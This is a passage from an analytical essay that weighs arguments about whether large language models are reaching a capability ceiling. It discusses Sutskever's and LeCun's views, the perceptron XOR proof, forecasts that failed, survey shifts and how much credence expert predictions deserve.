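Another Stanford publication, the annual AI Index, gave a different impression seven months earlier. Stark Insider's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* (2026) summarises it as finding that capability was accelerating, not plateauing, although models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. The two publications don't really conflict, because the AI Index mostly measured what models could do, while the AI100 panel also asked what might run short.

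The AAAI and AI100 reports share contributors, so they are not two independent expert verdicts. Michael Wooldridge chaired the AI100 panel and also sat on AAAI's. Peter Norvig, another AI100 member, had contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

### Arguments that do not rest on a trend

Some of the best-known sceptics accept that scores will keep rising. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, divides recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research after that. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that models generalise badly, and compared an LLM to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. The first student's contest results are real,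 but they are a weaker guide to how well that student would do at other work.

Ilya Sutskever expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), which is compatible with the scaling laws. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025), so he was not forecasting a plateau in benchmark scores. He also expected new ideas to matter more than scale. This fits Kaplan's description of 2026 quite well, although most of the new ideas went into improving LLMs.

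Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the architecture itself is wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes his view that "just scaling up LLMs" will not produce human-level AI. One of his arguments applies the earlier calculation about steps in a long task to single tokens. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, a model that writes 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. This version of his argument has held up poorly, because reasoning models regularly write that much and reach the right answer. They must therefore make far fewer fatal errors or be able to correct themselves.

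LeCun also argues that text alone carries too little information about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and predict an abstract description of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI adds that writers leave out the common sense they expect readers to have. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth develop normal intelligence without it. The argument is a good reason to expect LLMs to be weak at physical tasks, but a poorer reason to expect a limit in mathematics.

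On LessWrong, several writers separate shallow thinking, which applies known patterns, from deep thinking, which forms new concepts and builds on them over a long period. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis expected LLMs to keep improving, but not in ways that match the intuitive idea of a system getting generally smarter. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to help mainly where a program can check the answers, and thought AGI would probably need a different approach, perhaps in the 2030s. In February 2025, Cole Wyeth wrote that LLMs had never proved a theorem that anyone cared about or made an important new connection in science. Wyeth called this a crux, meaning that one should change one's mind if it stopped being true.

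LLMs passed that test in 2026. Ruthenis's forecast has been more accurate, because the largest gains did come in mathematics and programming, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. However, the proofs are evidence against a sharp distinction between shallow and deep thinking. If applying known patterns can settle conjectures that specialists could not settle for decades, then shallow thinking includes much of what people used to call deep.

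### The poor record of claims about limits

The obvious reply to these arguments is that experts have been wrong about the limits of neural networks before. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of perceptrons, the simplest such networks. The standard illustration uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. A perceptron answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1. It then needs:

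- b ≤ 0, for the inputs 0 and 0
- w₁ + b > 0, for 1 and 0
- w₂ + b > 0, for 0 and 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, for 1 and 1

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. The proof is correct, but a network with one more layer solves the problem easily. Minsky and Papert also doubted that more complex networks would achieve much, and even Marcus calls those doubts unduly pessimistic in hindsight. According to MIT Technology Review, the field had firmly decided by the 1980s that neural networks were a dead end.

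This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the predictions of failure that were wrong more than the ones that were right. Marcus lists expert systems, Bayesian networks and support vector machines as earlier fashions that fell short of expectations, along with IBM's Watson, which was supposed to revolutionise medicine but was eventually broken up and sold. Anyone who predicted that those methods would not lead to human-level AI was right. The record shows that experts often can't tell which limits are permanent, but LLMs may still have permanent limits.

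The perceptron also illustrates a stronger reply, which is that a limit on one component need not limit the whole system. For example, GPT-4's failure at long multiplication matters little once a model can work step by step or run a program. But if any addition to an LLM counts as progress for LLMs, no result could show that they had reached a ceiling.

Progress also doesn't require human-like understanding. Chess programs surpassed every human player decades ago, mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions. So even if Sutskever is right that models generalise poorly, they could still take over one profession after another, provided developers were willing to train them for each. Poor generalisation would make this slower and more expensive, and would leave gaps wherever developers hadn't thought to train them.

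### Forecasts of rapid progress that missed

Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. In 2022 Marcus reported that no radiologist had lost a job to it. The advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad, although job losses aren't quite a test of whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, which did not happen.

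Other optimistic forecasts are hedged like the pessimistic ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". His "could" deserves no more credit than Marcus's "may" and "perhaps". *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives numbers. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, its task lengths are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. If task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, the internal data would be about two years behind the scenario. The comparison is harsh because the scenario extrapolates from tidy programming tasks, but it describes companies automating their own research, which is messy work.

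Forecasters have also erred in the cautious direction, as Cotra did at the start of 2026.

Large surveys reduce the influence of any one personality, but their forecasts can still be unreliable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of nearly 3,000 machine learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. In the same organisation's survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. The estimate moved 13 years in one year, and 69 years with the wording of the question, so it can't reflect much firm knowledge.

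### How much weight forecasts deserve

Nearly everyone in this debate gains from being believed. Fortune notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on chips and energy. Investors such as Nathan Benaich, who has invested in AI companies since 2013, have a similar interest, though Benaich grades his past predictions each year, as he explains in *The State of AI Report 2026*. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, and its prospects are much better if ideas matter more than having the largest budget. Marcus has founded AI companies and written books arguing for the approach he recommends. Academics, who made up two thirds of AAAI's respondents, mostly can't afford to train frontier models, and many have spent their careers on other methods.

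None of this makes their arguments false, but it affects how much we should learn from hearing them again. A forecast is useful if the expert would have been unlikely to make it had the opposite been true. If you think there is a 20% chance that a plateau has begun, and a critic would announce one 90% of the time during a plateau and 80% of the time otherwise, the announcement should raise your estimate only to 22%. A year in which no new model clearly beats the best existing one should raise it from 20% to 80%, if such a year would happen 80% of the time during a plateau but only 5% of the time otherwise. These percentages are invented, but a critic who has given the same warning since 2022 is much closer to the first case, as is a chief executive who always expects AGI in two years.

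Direct measurements therefore deserve far more weight than forecasts on questions about current progress. They are much less useful for judging a ceiling that no model has reached, or work that nobody has found a good way to score. Expert arguments matter more on those questions, especially from people who, like Wyeth, say in advance what would prove them wrong.
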